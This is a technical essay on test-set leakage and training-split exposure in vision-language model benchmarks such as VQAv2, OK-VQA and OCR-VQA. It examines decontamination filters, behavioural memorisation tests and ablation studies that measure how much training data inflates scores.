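Each of these models was fine-tuned on only one dataset, and none of the datasets had its own test images in its training set, so the cleaning had no leakage to remove. The 0.58-point drop on VQAv2 therefore does not show how much leaked images had been adding to the score. The scores most likely fell because the models had less data to learn from, and some of the differences may be chance. GQA's score went up by 0.90 with 10% less data.

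Measuring how much shared images raise scores would require training one model on all 12 full datasets and another on all 12 cleaned ones. A third model, trained after deleting the same number of images at random, would show how much of the difference came from having less data. Lu and colleagues' main results include a joint model trained on cleaned data but not one trained on full data. The cleaned-data model averaged 69.08, better than the separate models trained on full data, so joint training helped even without shared test images. The study does establish that overlap was widespread and that removing it lowered scores very little.

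### Does it help to have seen the picture?

Lu and colleagues had a plausible reason to worry about images shared between datasets, even when the questions differ. If one dataset describes an object in a photograph as a "blue striped ball" and another asks what colour the striped ball is, a model trained on the description has effectively been trained on the answer.

Ramos and colleagues tested the effect of shared images on other tasks. They used OpenCLIP, a model trained on the web collection LAION, to classify the validation images of ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. To find shared images, they turned every image into a list of numbers and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. They counted pairs at 0.98 or above as identical and pairs from 0.95 up to 0.98 as near-identical.

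OpenCLIP got 54.18% of all the images right. It got 60.15% of the 271 images with an identical copy in LAION right, compared with 53.51% of a random sample of the same size. For the 2,281 images with a near-identical copy, it got 67.65% right, compared with 54.84% of a random sample of that size.

These differences are large, but I would not attribute all of them to memorization. Near-identical copies should help less than identical ones, yet here they were associated with a higher score.

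Pictures with many lookalikes on the web may simply show common objects that are easy to recognise. Without the near-identical images, the overall benchmark score fell by only 0.64 points.

The results of a second experiment are harder to explain by the images being easy. ImageNet's training set contains identical copies of 789 validation images, and 778 of the copies have a different label from the validation image. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on that set, scored 80.37% overall but only 29.18% on these 778. It classified all 11 images with matching labels correctly. The classifier seems to have remembered the labels it saw in training, even when they counted as wrong in the test.

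For OK-VQA, this suggests that the effect of a shared photograph depends on the text paired with it in training. A VQAv2 question about the colour of a teddy bear is unlikely to help a model answer a question about Theodore Roosevelt, but a detailed caption might. The simplest check is to score the model separately on the test photographs it has seen and on those it hasn't. One group may be easier than the other, so any gap can be compared with the gap for a model that never saw any of the photographs.

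### A decontamination pipeline, step by step

Developers who have the training data can search it for test items and delete them. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data for other developers, describes one method in an appendix to *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026). The method removes a training example only if both the image and the text match a test item.

Matching on images alone would remove useful training data, because many datasets ask different questions about the same photograph. Matching on text alone would be worse, because a stock question such as "What is the title of this chart?" appears with thousands of unrelated images.

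The method works as follows:

1. An image encoder called DINOv2 turns every training and test image into a list of numbers.
2. If a training image has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with any test image, the example goes on to the text check. All other examples stay in the training data.
3. The software joins each question to its answer, converts the text to lower case and cuts it into overlapping runs of four words, or three if the test item has fewer than ten words.
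4. It calculates the share of the test item's runs that also occur in the training example.
5. If that share is at least 0.8 for any test item, it deletes the training example.

Written as a formula, the text score is

*C* = |*N*(*e*) ∩ *N*(*t*)| / |*N*(*e*)|,

where *N*(*e*) is the set of word runs in the test item and *N*(*t*) is the set in the training example. Dividing by the test item's runs alone means that a copied question still scores 1 when it sits inside a much longer training text.

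The OCR-VQA question "Who is the author of this book?" and its answer "Wallace Nutting" have nine words in total, which make seven overlapping three-word sequences. A training example with the same question and a different author shares five of the seven, so it scores 0.71 and doesn't count as a match. If the software had compared the questions alone, every cover with that question would have scored 1.

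The text check is weaker for one-word answers. "How many slices of pizza are there?" with the answer "4" produces six runs, five of which also occur when the answer is "3". This overlap of 0.83 counts as a match, so only the image check keeps the software from deleting the question wherever it occurs.

The method can also miss real leaks. If someone rewrites the book question as "What is the name of this book's author?", the new version shares no run of three words with the original. It would score 0 and stay in the training data, even if the cover and answer were the same. This matters for instruction collections, whose developers often reword questions.

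DatologyAI adjusted these default thresholds for some benchmarks after having a language model judge samples of the matches. For benchmarks with no useful text, the method compares only the images and requires a similarity of at least 0.995.

Across 62 evaluations, the filter removed 0.19% of the training data. Matches with VQAv2 made up 0.071% of the data and matches with OCR-VQA 0.025%. The starting collection had about ten million examples, so the filter would have removed roughly 19,000, including about 7,100 for VQAv2 and 2,500 for OCR-VQA. A small percentage of a large collection can still cover a noticeable part of a test set.

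Lu and colleagues treat any test photograph in the training data as a leak and would delete it whatever question came with it, whereas DatologyAI keeps the photograph if the text differs. DatologyAI's rule is reasonable for building a good model, but Lu and colleagues' rule is safer for a strict comparison on OK-VQA, because DatologyAI's would leave in any VQAv2 question about an OK-VQA test photograph.

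### Overlap rates in large collections

Wiedmann and colleagues ran their image check, with a similarity threshold of 0.95, on FineVision and three older collections. They then trained a small model on each collection with and without the matching images, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks. The second-to-last column in the table below is the rate multiplied by the number of images in the collection.

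| Collection | Images | Share flagged | Flagged images, approximate | Drop after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | 61,000 | 2.8 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | 54,000 | 2.7 points |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | 124,000 | 3.7 points |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | 176,000 | 1.6 points |

FineVision has the lowest rate of flagged images but the largest number, because it is much bigger than the other collections. Neither figure measures how much of a given test set has leaked, since a collection may contain the same photograph many times. Lu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues report that leakage as the share of test images that also occur in the training data.

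The drops are large for such small deletions. Lu and colleagues removed about 11% of their training data and lost 0.22 points on average, while the model trained on The Cauldron lost 2.8 points when about 3% of its images were removed. The models and benchmarks differ, but the contrast suggests that the flagged images were unusually valuable for these tests. Some of that value was probably leakage, but some may have been legitimate, because the filter also flagged charts that used the same template as a test chart with different numbers. The 11 benchmarks don't include VQAv2, OK-VQA or OCR-VQA, so the drops can't be used to correct scores on those three.

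### Cleaned data can still contain the training split

These filters check only for test items, so they don't remove training-split data. FineVision contains 443,757 VQAv2 questions, exactly the size of the VQAv2 training split, and 801,579 OCR-VQA questions, about the size of the OCR-VQA training split.

A model trained on a fully cleaned FineVision would therefore still be exposed to VQAv2 and OCR-VQA. Describing training data as "decontaminated" makes leaked test answers less of a concern, but it doesn't justify calling the model's scores zero-shot.

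## Testing a model whose training data are not published

When developers don't publish their training data, the main evidence is how the model behaves. Most behavioural tests are designed to detect memorisation. A tester changes benchmark questions in ways that should barely affect a model that can work out the answers, then checks whether the score falls.

In such a test, a drop in score on the test questions points to test-set leakage. A model exposed only to the training split has not seen those questions, so a tester looking for that exposure needs to use the training questions instead.

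### Shuffled options and missing words

Song and colleagues, who also traced models' data sources by hand, built two memorisation tests called MM-Detect. In one, for multiple-choice questions, the tester shuffles the options so that the right answer changes position, then repeats the question. A model that has only memorised that the answer was "B" will now get it wrong.

The other test is for captions. The tester uses Google Translate to translate a published caption into Chinese and back into English, which mostly keeps the meaning but changes the wording. The tester then hides one noun, verb or adjective in each version and asks the model to fill the gap. A model trained on the caption should do better with the original wording.

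Both tests use the same main statistic,

Δ = accuracy after the change − accuracy before it,

and a clearly negative Δ suggests memorisation. Song and colleagues also report Φ, the share of questions that the model got right before the change and wrong after it. They intend Φ to catch a few leaked questions that don't move the average.

To check the tests, they trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 with and without particular data:

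| Training data | Tested on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ScienceQA | ScienceQA test | 61.4 | 61.5 | about 0 |
| With 1,340 ScienceQA test questions | ScienceQA test | 71.5 | 68.1 | −3.4 |
| With 2,000 ScienceQA training questions | ScienceQA test | 64.3 | 63.8 | −0.5 |
| No COCO captions | COCO validation | 32.5 | 31.9 | −0.6 |
| With COCO training captions | COCO validation | 38.1 | 34.9 | −3.2 |

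The option test detected the leaked test questions but barely detected training on the training questions. That training raised accuracy by 2.9 points with the options in their original order and by 2.3 points with them shuffled, so most of the gain did not depend on remembering the options' positions.

Song and colleagues count the Δ of −0.5 as a detection, but it amounts to about seven questions out of 1,340. After the shuffle, the released LLaVA-1.5 went from right to wrong on 10.5% of the questions and from wrong to right on about 11.8%, for a Δ of +1.3. When that many answers change, chance alone would typically move Δ by about 1.3 points in either direction.

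The caption test detected exposure better. The model trained on COCO's training captions had a Δ of −3.2 on validation captions that were not in its training data. It had probably learned how COCO's annotators phrase things, and the translation removed some of that advantage. However, the released LLaVA-1.5 should have been trained on the same COCO data, and its Δ was only −0.6, so this result may not be reliable.

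Song and colleagues then tested nine open models and three proprietary ones on ScienceQA, three caption datasets (COCO, NoCaps and Vintage) and MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions should be impossible to answer without the picture. On ScienceQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell the most, by 5.3 points on the training questions and 2.4 on the test questions. An exposed model might well show this pattern, and 5.3 points is too much to be chance. But a preference for certain answer positions could also cause a fall.

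InternVL2 shows that a model can pass the test despite having been exposed to the benchmark. According to Song and colleagues, its tuning data include ScienceQA, yet shuffling raised its accuracy on the test questions by 0.8 points and lowered it on the training questions by only 0.3. The model was right more than 92% of the time in either order. Its Φ on the test questions was 1.7%, the lowest of the 12 models. Fuyu-8B had the highest, 14.9%, but it got only 37% of the questions right and was probably guessing at many of them.

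The test may also produce false alarms. Song and colleagues chose Vintage for contrast because it was recent and so less likely to have leaked, but Phi-3-Vision and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 5.7 and 5.3 points on it, which counts as "severe" leakage on the paper's scale.

### Removing the picture

Song and colleagues also gave MMStar questions without pictures to six language models that vision-language models are built on. A correct answer might mean that the question had leaked into the language model's text data. To discourage guessing, they told the models to say "I don't know" when unsure. With this instruction, LLaMA2-7B got 25.6% right, down from 44.8% without it. However, it said "I don't know" to only 238 of 1,000 questions, and random guessing among four options would get a quarter right.

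This test is even harder to interpret on VQAv2, where many answers are easy to guess. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* reports that seven models scored between 38.9% and 43.3% without the picture. Goyal and colleagues' question-only model did about as well after learning from the training split, so a score of around 40% without pictures does not indicate leakage. It might indicate exposure to VQAv2, since a model new to the dataset should be worse at guessing its annotators' answers, but a tester would need scores from unexposed models to check this.

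### Editing the picture so that the answer changes

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, change the picture instead of the text. One of their examples is a road photograph with the question "What is the speed limit on this road?" The options are 25, 35 and 45, and the sign reads 35. The method has four steps:

1. Pick one of the wrong options at random, such as 45, as the new answer.
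2. Have GPT-4o write a detailed description of a picture in which that answer would be right.
3. Have an image generator draw the new picture, following the outlines of the original.
4. Discard any picture for which the question no longer has one clear answer.

A model that reads the new sign answers 45, while one that has memorised the question answers 35. The statistic is again accuracy after the change minus accuracy before it. Park and colleagues treat any fall in accuracy as evidence of leakage.

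The test uses edited versions of 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday scenes, and 495 of the 1,500 in MMStar. The edited questions are often easier than the originals because the image generator tends to draw the important detail larger. A model that hasn't seen the benchmark should therefore score at least as well on them as on the originals, so the tester doesn't need an uncontaminated model for comparison.

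Park and colleagues created models with known leakage by training LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL further on the benchmark questions for one to three passes. In some runs they updated the model's own parameters, and in others they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and needs fewer computing resources. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Benchmark | Original pictures | Edited pictures | Difference |
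|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no added training | MMStar | 37.78 | 69.29 | +31.51 |
| LLaVA-1.5, one pass with LoRA | MMStar | 52.53 | 44.24 | −8.29 |
| LLaVA-1.5, three passes with LoRA | MMStar | 54.34 | 38.18 | −16.16 |
| Qwen2-VL, no added training | MMStar | 62.02 | 78.18 | +16.16 |
| Qwen2-VL, three passes, language model only | MMStar | 98.99 | 55.96 | −43.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5, no added training | RealWorldQA | 52.05 | 56.36 | +4.31 |
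| LLaVA-1.5, questions mixed into 665,000 examples, one pass | RealWorldQA | 51.82 | 50.00 | −1.82 |

Every contaminated model did worse on the edited pictures, including models trained on reworded questions. The method also worked with real photographs from NaturalBench, which contains pairs of similar pictures with different answers to the same question. After training on one picture from each pair, LLaVA-1.5 scored up to 46 points lower on the other.

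Several earlier tests missed some of these models:

- CircularEval rotates the answer options and gives credit only if the model is right every time. It missed the LLaVA-1.5 trained on MMStar for three passes with LoRA, which scored 54.34 normally and 55.56 under the stricter rule.
- "Choice confusion" replaces the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, which should make the question easier. It missed every contaminated LLaVA-1.5 on MMStar, because those models improved too, though by less than the clean one.
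- Comparing scores without the picture requires a clean version of the model. It also missed one LLaVA-1.5 whose score without pictures had fallen from 19.39 to 8.69 after three passes.
- Three tests based on word probabilities or on completing the benchmark's text showed no consistent difference between clean and contaminated models.

Park and colleagues also rate MM-Detect's option shuffling as unreliable, which is at odds with Song and colleagues' own experiments.

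The picture test looks stronger, but most of these experiments used much heavier leakage than a developer would probably cause by accident. In the more realistic case, in the last row of the table, the leaked questions didn't raise the score at all, and the difference of −1.82 comes from eight questions out of 440. On MMStar, a slightly contaminated model could also go undetected, because the edited questions are so much easier. A clean LLaVA-1.5 gains 31.51 points on them, so leakage would have to cancel out that gain before the score fell.

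Park and colleagues also tried the test on four other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four did better on the edited RealWorldQA pictures. Park and colleagues had assumed these models were clean, and the results fit that assumption but don't prove it.

A tester could look for training-split exposure by editing VQAv2's training pictures and checking whether the model still gives the published answers. The signal would probably be weak for a model like LLaVA-1.5, which made only one pass through its training data, but VQAv2 has enough training questions to test thousands of them. OCR-VQA would be harder to test because the image generator would have to draw a new title or author's name on the cover, and Park and colleagues found it poor at drawing text. The method may not suit OK-VQA, because it works only when the picture determines the answer.

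### Word probabilities and lookalike images

With an open-weight model, a tester can also see the probability the model assigns to each word of the correct answer. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Membership tests use this tendency to judge whether an example was in the training data.

Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, tried several of these tests on four open models, using the medical question-answering benchmarks SLAKE-En, PathVQA and VQA-RAD. They added BLIP-2, which has no documented training on medical questions, as a control, and this changed their conclusions.

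One of the tests, Min-K%++, leaves the question unchanged. For each word or word piece *t* in the reference answer, it calculates

*z<sub>t</sub>* = (log *p<sub>t</sub>* − *μ<sub>t</sub>*) / *σ<sub>t</sub>*,

where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability the model gave it, and *μ<sub>t</sub>* and *σ<sub>t</sub>* are the mean and spread of the log-probabilities the model gave to all possible continuations at that point. The score for the question is the average of the lowest 20% of these values. A high score means that even the least expected parts of the answer didn't surprise the model much.

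Xu and colleagues flagged a model if more than 5% of its scores on a benchmark were over 100 units above the median of the other models. On SLAKE-En, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision both reached about 24%. The same 25 questions were also easiest for both models, which looked like strong evidence that both had trained on the same leaked data.

Xu and colleagues then added BLIP-2. It reached 19.8%, about the same as the other two in the new comparison, and had the same 25 questions. The other models had looked suspicious because Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 scored low on the whole benchmark, which pulled the median down. Xu and colleagues withdrew their original interpretation and advise against using either signal without an outside control.

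Another test looks at the order of the questions. If a model trained on a benchmark file in its published order, it may find that order more probable than others. Xu and colleagues compared the published order with 10,000 random ones and calculated

*p* = (1 + *k*) / 10,001,

where *k* is the number of random orders that scored at least as high as the published one. A small *p* suggests that the model has seen the file.

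This test also needed the control, BLIP-2. LLaVA-OneVision had a *p* of 0.002 on PathVQA, but BLIP-2 had 0.0016, probably because the PathVQA file groups questions by source image. On SLAKE-En, Qwen2.5-VL had a *p* of 0.0005, while BLIP-2 and a second control, InstructBLIP, showed nothing unusual. On a public copy of a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, five models gave a signal and BLIP-2 did not. That copy has only a training split, so this result is the closest the audit comes to detecting training-split exposure.

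Even these results are open to doubt. Xu and colleagues could test new orders by rearranging saved scores for individual questions, without running the model again. The model therefore wasn't reading the questions as one sequence, and the test mainly measures how easy and hard questions are arranged in the file. BLIP-2 is a good control for that only if the same questions are hard for it. Developers also tend to shuffle their training data, which would leave no file order for the model to memorize.

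Xu and colleagues also looked for leaked images. Since they didn't have the models' training data, they searched a public collection of 1.85 million figures from medical papers that many developers use. They used an encoder to find the figure most similar to each test image, and flagged the image if the match was closer than 99% of the nearest matches between figures in the collection. This flagged 19.8% of SLAKE-En's images with one encoder and 4.2% with a stricter one.

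They then looked at all 20 flagged images by eye. At most one was a duplicate, and the rest showed the same kind of scan from a different patient. The models also didn't consistently assign higher probabilities to the correct answers for the flagged images. A similar search for COCO photographs would probably give clearer matches, since everyday scenes vary more than chest X-rays. But finding a photograph in a public collection doesn't prove that a developer used it, and training on the photograph doesn't mean that a model saw the benchmark's questions.

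### Uneven scores on related datasets

A tester can also check whether a model scores much higher on an old benchmark than on new questions of the same kind. Unlike most memorisation tests, this check can in principle reveal exposure to the training split, because what a model learns about VQAv2's annotators should help it less on questions written by other people.

It is difficult to find a second dataset that is equally hard. In *VolDoGer*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2024) made one that looks suitable. They took yes/no questions from VQAv2 and had an image generator redraw the photographs as cartoons, pencil drawings and oil paintings. GPT-4o reworded the questions and replaced any answers that no longer fitted.

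Training on photographs alone produced uneven scores. A model based on BLIP got 59.19% right on photographs and between 50.29% and 51.32% on the redrawn versions. A tester might conclude from a gap like this that a model had trained on VQAv2.

Inferring a model's training data from its best score would be risky, as another of Choi and colleagues' results shows. They trained a different model on photographs, cartoons and pencil drawings but no oil paintings. Its best score was on oil paintings, the one style missing from its training data, where it scored 75.88%, compared with 55.65% on photographs. The redrawn sets evidently differ from the originals in more than style, and Choi and colleagues note that the mix of answers had changed.

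Comparing models is more informative than looking at one model's gap. When Choi and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the three redrawn styles and no photographs, it scored 45.53% on photographs, about ten points lower. A tester who suspects that a model has trained on VQAv2 could therefore measure the same gap for LLaVA-1.5, which was exposed to the dataset, and for IDEFICS, which wasn't. If the suspected model's gap is close to LLaVA-1.5's and far from IDEFICS's, exposure is more likely. Other differences between the models could still explain the result, so it would be better to compare several models of each kind.

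### Why an exposed model can pass

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's score is the sum of three parts: *g* for general ability, *h* for what it has learned about the dataset's habits, and *m* for remembered test questions. The habits include which answers are common and how annotators word them. A memorisation test changes the questions so that remembering them no longer helps:

Δ = (*g* + *h*) − (*g* + *h* + *m*) = −*m*.

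An exposed model may gain many points from these habits and still have a Δ of zero, because the habits help just as much after the change as before it. In the speed-limit example, a model trained on thousands of similar questions would have learned to look for the sign and answer with a number, and it would do so for either picture.

The caption test is a partial exception because translation changes the wording, which is one of the dataset's regular patterns. Using the training questions also avoids the problem, since *m* then represents memorized training questions. But a model may retain little from examples it was trained on only once, and if it can answer the questions anyway, as InternVL2 could, the test will detect nothing.

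### What a judge can write

If the developers' documents or data show that a model is exposed, passing a memorisation test doesn't change the entry, so InternVL2 remains "exposed" for ScienceQA. If the only evidence is the model's behaviour, a judge should enter "probably exposed" at most, and name the test and the controls. Xu and colleagues likewise describe their signals as circumstantial evidence, not proof.

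"No evidence of leakage" means that someone tested the benchmark's own questions for leakage and found nothing. The label should come with the name of the test and the number of questions, because a small or weak test would often miss a real leak. It covers only the test questions, so a model can be both "exposed" and labelled "no evidence of leakage".

"Unknown" applies when the documents don't settle the question and nobody has run a suitable test. None of the studies above ran a memorisation test on VQAv2, OK-VQA or OCR-VQA, so "unknown" is the correct entry for all three for most models with unpublished training data.

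Calling a model "clean" is equivalent to entering a plain "no" for the benchmark, and it needs the same proof from the developers. A finding of "no evidence of leakage" or "unknown" is not enough. If a judge writes "clean" without that proof, readers may mistake the score of a model exposed to the benchmark for a zero-shot score.

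## Measuring how many points a training split adds

The most direct way to measure the value of a training split is an ablation. Developers train a model with and without the split, keep everything else the same, and compare the test scores. Liu and colleagues published one for the GQA training split while turning the first LLaVA into LLaVA-1.5. They changed one thing at a time and tested each version on GQA, MME and MM-Vet, which tests open-ended conversation about pictures.

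| Change at this step | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | not given | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| Add VQAv2 | 47.0 | 1,197.0 | 27.7 |
| Ask for a single word or phrase | 46.8 | 1,323.8 | 26.3 |
| Larger connector | 47.3 | 1,355.2 | 27.8 |
| Add OK-VQA, OCR-VQA and two similar datasets | 50.0 | 1,377.6 | 29.6 |
| Add questions about image regions | 50.3 | 1,426.5 | 30.8 |
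| Higher image resolution | 51.4 | 1,450 | 30.3 |
| Add GQA | 62.0 | 1,469.2 | 30.7 |
| Add text-only conversations | 62.0 | 1,510.7 | 31.1 |
| Language model with 13 billion parameters | 63.3 | 1,531.3 | 36.1 |

The GQA step isolates the effect because the language model, the image resolution and the rest of the training data stayed the same. It raised the GQA score by 10.6 points, whereas switching to a language model nearly twice the size added only 1.3. The same step raised MME by 19.2 points, about 1% of its 2,000-point scale, and MM-Vet by 0.4. If the GQA questions had made the model much better at understanding pictures in general, these two scores should have risen more.

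Learning to give short answers can't explain much of the 10.6 points, because the model had already learned that from VQAv2. It probably learned GQA's own conventions instead. Software generated GQA's questions from templates, and the answers come from a small vocabulary. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022) found that 1,533 answers cover 99.8% of GQA's questions.

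The experiment has two weaknesses. Liu and colleagues give one result per step, so a change as small as 0.4 may be due to chance. Adding GQA also made the training set larger, and they didn't test adding the same amount of other visual data. The next step did add more data without changing the GQA score, but that data consisted of conversations without pictures.

Even so, the ablation shows how misleading an unequal comparison can be. InstructBLIP, which had no GQA training, scored 49.5. LLaVA-1.5 led it by 1.9 points before the GQA step and by 12.5 points after it.

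### Four models before and after training

Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, ran a much larger experiment that included VQAv2, OK-VQA and OCR-VQA. To find out which skills the tests share, they trained models on one task at a time and looked at which other scores changed.

Tiong and colleagues used four models from 2023: BLIP-2, the first LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl. They left out InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL because these had already been trained on many question-answering datasets. They trained each of the four models separately on each of 23 source tasks, then tested the original and the 23 trained versions on 29 target tasks, which gave 4 × 24 × 29 = 2,784 scores.

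To compare tests with different scales, they converted each score to

*a<sub>ij</sub>* = (*b<sub>ij</sub>* − *b<sub>0j</sub>*) / (max<sub>*k*</sub> *b<sub>kj</sub>* − *b<sub>0j</sub>*),

where *b<sub>ij</sub>* is the model's score on target task *j* after training on source task *i*, *b<sub>0j</sub>* is its score before any of this training, and the maximum is its best score on *j* after training on any source task *k*. (The formula as printed takes the maximum over target tasks, but the results fit this version.) A value of 1 means the best source task, which is usually the benchmark's own training split. A negative value means that the training did harm.

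For example, LLaVA scored 35.7 on VQAv2 before training, 52.2 after training on OK-VQA and 72.5 after training on VQAv2. The value for OK-VQA is therefore (52.2 − 35.7) / (72.5 − 35.7) = 0.45, so OK-VQA gave LLaVA 45% of the gain that VQAv2 did.

The scale exaggerates losses when a model has little to gain. After training on OCR-VQA, BLIP-2 fell 27.4 points on VQAv2, from 63.0 to 35.6. Its best gain was only 9.4 points, and dividing the loss by that gain gives a value of −2.9. The ordinary scores are easier to interpret. The table below gives them before and after training on each benchmark's own training split, with the model writing its answers freely.

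| Model | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | OCR-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 63.0 → 72.4 | 40.9 → about 51.5 | about 37 → about 57 |
| LLaVA | 35.7 → 72.5 | 36.4 → 56.3 | about 15 → about 61 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.2 → 68.7 | 0.1 → 54.1 | about 0 → about 53 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.0 → about 67.5 | 0.0 → 59.4 | 0.0 → about 60 |

On VQAv2, the training split added from 9 to 68 points. The models' scores ranged from 0 to 63 before training and were all within about five points of each other afterwards. Most of the original differences must have come from something other than vision, because it is unlikely that two of these models started with no visual ability and then caught up with BLIP-2 in 10,000 training steps.

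The gain also depends on how thoroughly the developers train the model. Tiong and colleagues trained only BLIP-2's connector and kept its image encoder and language model fixed. Li and colleagues' best fine-tuned BLIP-2 scored about ten points higher on VQAv2, although it also had more training data.

The OK-VQA scores may be slightly too high. Tiong and colleagues saved each model every 1,000 steps and used a validation set to choose the best version. For OK-VQA, that set may have been training questions they had set aside, or it may have been the test split, which is misleadingly labelled as validation. Choosing a version by its test score would inflate the result.

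### Training on VQAv2 also raises OK-VQA scores

A model doesn't need to train on OK-VQA's own questions to get most of the gain:

| Model | OK-VQA before training | After VQAv2 only | After OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 40.9 | 48.2 | about 51.5 |
| LLaVA | 36.4 | 55.5 | 56.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.1 | 50.2 | 54.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.0 | 54.2 | 59.4 |

For LLaVA, training on VQAv2 gave 96% of the gain from training on OK-VQA. This makes sense because the two datasets are very similar. Shared images can't explain the gain, since VQAv2's training split contains none of OK-VQA's test photographs.

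Training on VQAv2 can therefore raise a model's OK-VQA score greatly even when OK-VQA is held out. Qwen-VL's score probably benefited in this way, which would give it an advantage over IDEFICS even if Qwen-VL was never trained on OK-VQA questions.

The benefit isn't automatic. BLIP-2 scored 63.0 on VQAv2 before any of this training and 57.7 after training on OK-VQA.

### How much comes from learning to answer briefly

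A training split can teach a model the dataset's answer format, common answers and wording, and question types, as well as improving its skill with images.

Tiong and colleagues also tested a multiple-choice version of each question-answering benchmark, which separates the effect of answer form from other effects fairly well. Each question has five options, of which one or two are right. The wrong options are answers to other questions, chosen because InstructBLIP assigned them a high probability. The software picks the option whose words have the highest average probability under the model being tested, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. A model that would have written "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" can still get the point for "yellow".

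| Model | VQAv2, written answers | VQAv2, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 63.0 → 72.4 | 64.7 → about 71.3 |
| LLaVA | 35.7 → 72.5 | 44.5 → 67.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.2 → 68.7 | 48.6 → 66.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.0 → about 67.5 | 48.0 → 65.3 |

Before training on VQAv2, MiniGPT-4 got almost no written answers right, but it chose the right option 48.6% of the time on multiple-choice questions. Guessing would score between 20% and 40%, so it evidently used some information from the pictures. Training raised its written score by 68.5 points and its multiple-choice score by 17.7. This contrast suggests that most of the written gain came from learning how to answer, but the tests have different scales, so the difference between the two gains doesn't measure the effect of format.

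MiniGPT-4's scores after training on other datasets support this:

| Training data | Training examples | VQAv2, written | VQAv2, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 48.6 |
| ScienceQA | 6,000 | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| Hateful Memes | 9,000 | 48.1 | 54.2 |
| OK-VQA | 9,000 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| OCR-VQA | 802,000 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| VQAv2 | 444,000 | 68.7 | 66.3 |

ScienceQA has multiple-choice questions from science textbooks, which have little in common with VQAv2's everyday photographs. Training on it still raised the written score by 48.5 points, about 70% of what training on VQAv2 added, while the multiple-choice score fell by 3.0. The model seems to have learned to stop after a few words, and there is no sign here that it got better at understanding photographs. Training on Hateful Memes, where the task is only to decide whether a meme is hateful, had nearly the same effect on the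 written score.

Training on about 9,000 OK-VQA questions brought MiniGPT-4 to 56.2. Adding VQAv2, which has almost 50 times as many questions, added another 12.5 points when the model wrote its answers and 11.0 points in multiple choice. This second gain may come from knowledge of VQAv2's answers and question types, better vision, or more varied data. It probably doesn't come from learning the format, because it is similar in both tests.

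OK-VQA has few questions, but a model can train on them many times. Tiong and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 for up to 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, or 1.28 million examples. The model could have gone through OK-VQA about 140 times but VQAv2 only about three times. Still, a model can clearly learn a benchmark's format from a small part of a training split. Liu and colleagues found that they could randomly remove up to 75% of LLaVA-1.5's training mixture without a significant loss in performance. A developer who used "only a sample" of VQAv2 should therefore still mark the model as exposed.

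LLaVA is an even clearer example of a gain from format. Training on OCR-VQA's book covers raised its written score on VQAv2 from 35.7 to 54.6, about half the gain from training on VQAv2 itself, but its multiple-choice score only went from 44.5 to 44.7. However, the same training raised the multiple-choice scores of MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl by 8.5 and 11.8 points, so those models may have learned more than format from the book covers.

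The answer format used in training can also lower a score. After training on long picture descriptions, LLaVA scored 0.0 on VQAv2 when it had to write the answer and 34.5 when the questions were multiple choice. It had lost some but not all of its ability to pick the right answer. Across all four models, training on tasks with answers of more than 40 words lowered scores on short-answer tasks by an average of 0.90 on the normalised scale, compared with 0.03 for training on other short-answer tasks.

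One of the source tasks gives the model a picture and an answer from VQAv2's training data and has it write the question. After this training, LLaVA's written score fell from 35.7 to 16.0, while its multiple-choice score rose by 3.2 points. The multiple-choice scores of MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl fell. All three models had trained on the benchmark's photographs, questions and answers, but they got little or none of the usual advantage. The number of points that exposure to a training split adds depends on what the model had to learn to write.

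Training changed MiniGPT-4's answers a lot even though its image encoder and language model stayed fixed. Tiong and colleagues trained only the connector, a layer with 3 million parameters that passes information about the picture to the language model. Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for a similar effect in InstructBLIP. The language model receives the connector's output as part of its input, so the connector can learn to produce output that works like an instruction to be brief. Learning a benchmark's format this well can make a model less useful for other tasks. In their example, InstructBLIP answered just "yes" when asked to explain in detail whether a picture was unusual.

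### Common answers and familiar questions

Agrawal and colleagues' experiments are more informative about the quirks of particular datasets, because every model they compared had already learned to answer questions about pictures. They trained separate versions of two older models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, on each of four datasets (VQAv2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz), then tested every version on the validation splits of all four. The relevant comparison is between a model trained on the dataset it is tested on and a model trained on a different dataset, with both answering the same questions.

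On every test set, the model trained on the matching dataset clearly outscored models trained on other datasets. The smallest gap was 5.3 points, for an ALBEF trained on VQAv2 and tested on Visual Genome. The largest gaps were on VizWiz, whose photographs are often blurred or miss the object being asked about. Models trained on VQAv2 scored highest on datasets they weren't trained on. Training set size alone doesn't explain this, because Visual Genome has about twice as many training questions as VQAv2.

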